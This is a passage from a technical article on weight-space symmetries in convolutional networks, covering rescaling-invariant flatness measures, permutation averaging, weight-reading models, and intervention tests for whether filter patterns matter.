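An invariant measure removes the need to choose among equivalent sets of weights, but it discards information. Cosine similarity, for example, ignores vector length. It is also easy to choose a measure that is invariant to too few changes. This happened in research on flat minima, where *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) showed that rescaling can make the same solution look arbitrarily sharp or flat. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed multiplying the flatness measure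 by the squared norm of the weights, which cancels a factor shared by a whole layer. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that separate factors for each neuron can still change such measures.

Suppose two channels each have one incoming weight of 1, and the loss has a second derivative of 1 with respect to each weight. The total squared weight times the total second derivative is 2 · 2 = 4. If one channel is rescaled so that its weight becomes 10 and the network's function stays the same, the second derivative for that weight falls to 1/100, and the product becomes 101 · 1.01 ≈ 102. Multiplying each squared weight by its own second derivative and then adding gives 2 before and after the rescaling.

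The most thorough invariants depend only on the function the network computes. For each image, Armenta computes a matrix with one row per class and one column per input value, plus a column for the biases. In a ReLU network, each entry is the input value times the derivative of the class score with respect to it. Weight changes that preserve the function leave this matrix the same, except at rare inputs where some ReLU receives exactly zero. For an ImageNet classifier, the matrix has about 150 million entries per image, and none of them belongs to a particular filter, so it can't be used to study individual filters. In Armenta's tests, the matrix also did worse than ordinary activations at detecting images altered to fool an AlexNet, with five of the six detectors and on all 16 kinds of attack.

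Averaging the analysis over every order of the filters works in principle, but even a single layer usually has far too many orders. Dym and colleagues prove that an unweighted average over fewer orders can again change abruptly when the input changes slightly. If the weights in the average depend on the input, at most $(n-1)d$ orders are enough to avoid these jumps for $n$ distinct vectors with $d$ entries each. For 128 filters with 576 weights each, that is still 73,152 orders.

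For rescaling, averaging can leave all of the dependence on the starting weights in place. With the powers of two above, the average factor is about 2.27, so a filter of length 1 has an average length of 2.27 over its copies, while an equivalent filter of length 10 has an average of 22.7. No probability distribution treats all positive factors equally, so one has to fix the filter sizes by a rule before averaging.

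### Models that read weights

A newer approach is to train a second network that takes the weights of other networks as input and predicts something about them, such as their accuracy. Its designers can build in the symmetries, most simply by processing every channel with the same function and averaging the results, so that the order of the channels doesn't affect the prediction. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes how such designs spread from fully connected networks to convolutional networks and then to other architectures.

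Kozyra and Bronstein built a model of this kind on top of their program for finding shared channel orders. Reordering a network's channels leaves the model's output exactly the same, but rescaling them can change it. They tested the model by having it rank small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 by accuracy, using only the networks' weights. Its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.933 with the true one, meaning about 96.7% of pairs were in the right order. ScaleGMN, whose output is also unchanged by rescaling, reached 0.941, or about 97.1% of pairs.

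Despite the small gap, a model's predictions could still change on randomly rescaled copies of the networks. The networks in the collection have not been rescaled since training, so the model can learn which weight sizes are typical and even use them as clues. The test above can check whether its predictions change under rescaling by treating the model as the analysis.

A model can also learn the symmetries during training. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes work that adds rescaled copies of ReLU networks to the training data, which reduces overfitting. *Text2Weight* (2025), a system that generates weights from text descriptions, uses randomly reordered copies and a penalty that applies when its output isn't reordered in the same way as its input. The paper reports that the penalty works better than the copies alone. Models trained in either way respect the symmetries only approximately.

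The main drawbacks of these models are that they need many trained networks to learn from and that they produce a prediction rather than an account of the filters. Kozyra and Bronstein's model also compresses all the cells of a kernel into a vector of fixed size, which can lose information when kernels are large. There is little theory so far to guide the use of these models on convolutional networks. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) determines which functions such models can represent, but only when their input networks are fully connected.

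### A stable pattern can be irrelevant

If the next-layer weights of filters C and D in the example were zero, the two filters would have no effect on the output. They would still form a stable group by cosine similarity, because the test never changes a filter's direction.

Only an intervention can show whether a pattern matters. One can remove the filters in a group, or replace each channel with its average over the data, and compare the change in the outputs with the change from removing random groups of the same size. The outputs should be measured before any retraining, because the kernel-replacement experiments showed that retraining the other weights can make up for most of the damage.

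The effects of different filters can also partly cancel. On the input (1, 2), removing both C and D changes the output from 30 to 27, but removing only C raises it to 40, and removing only D lowers it to 17. Removing filters one at a time as well as together therefore helps to show effects that would otherwise be missed.

The intervention itself also has to have the same effect on the original network and the rescaled copy. Removing filter A meets this requirement because it lowers the output by 16 in both. Adding 0.1 to the filter's first weight does not, because it raises the output by 0.2 in the original and by 0.4 in the copy. Adding noise of a fixed size to the weights therefore affects equivalent networks differently.

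A finding can pass this test even if training didn't produce it. The number of filters in a layer, for example, passes in every network, trained or not. It's therefore useful to run the analysis on an untrained network too. If the same pattern appears there, training didn't create it. The test also covers only the changes one samples, and a ReLU network may have accidental symmetries that aren't among them. And since all the copies compute the same function, a stable result may still not appear when someone trains the network again.

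### A result that moves can still describe training

Training is more likely to reach some equivalent settings than others. Weight decay favours balanced filters, and without it the filters' sizes after training still partly depend on the starting weights. The survey by Zhao and colleagues cites a proof that, for losses with a rescaling symmetry, the noise in gradient descent also biases training towards balanced solutions. In small two-layer networks, the quantities that training conserves correlated strongly with how fast the networks learned.

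A finding about raw filter sizes may fail the test and still be correct as a statement about training. For example, filters in the third layer may end up shorter than those in the second under a particular training recipe. The sizes alone can't support the conclusion that the third layer matters less, because that is a claim about the function.

Researchers can test a claim about training by training several networks with the same settings but different random starts, repeating the training with one setting changed, such as the strength of weight decay, and comparing the raw weights. Random rescaling is the wrong check for such a claim because it overwrites the weight scales that training produced, which are the evidence.
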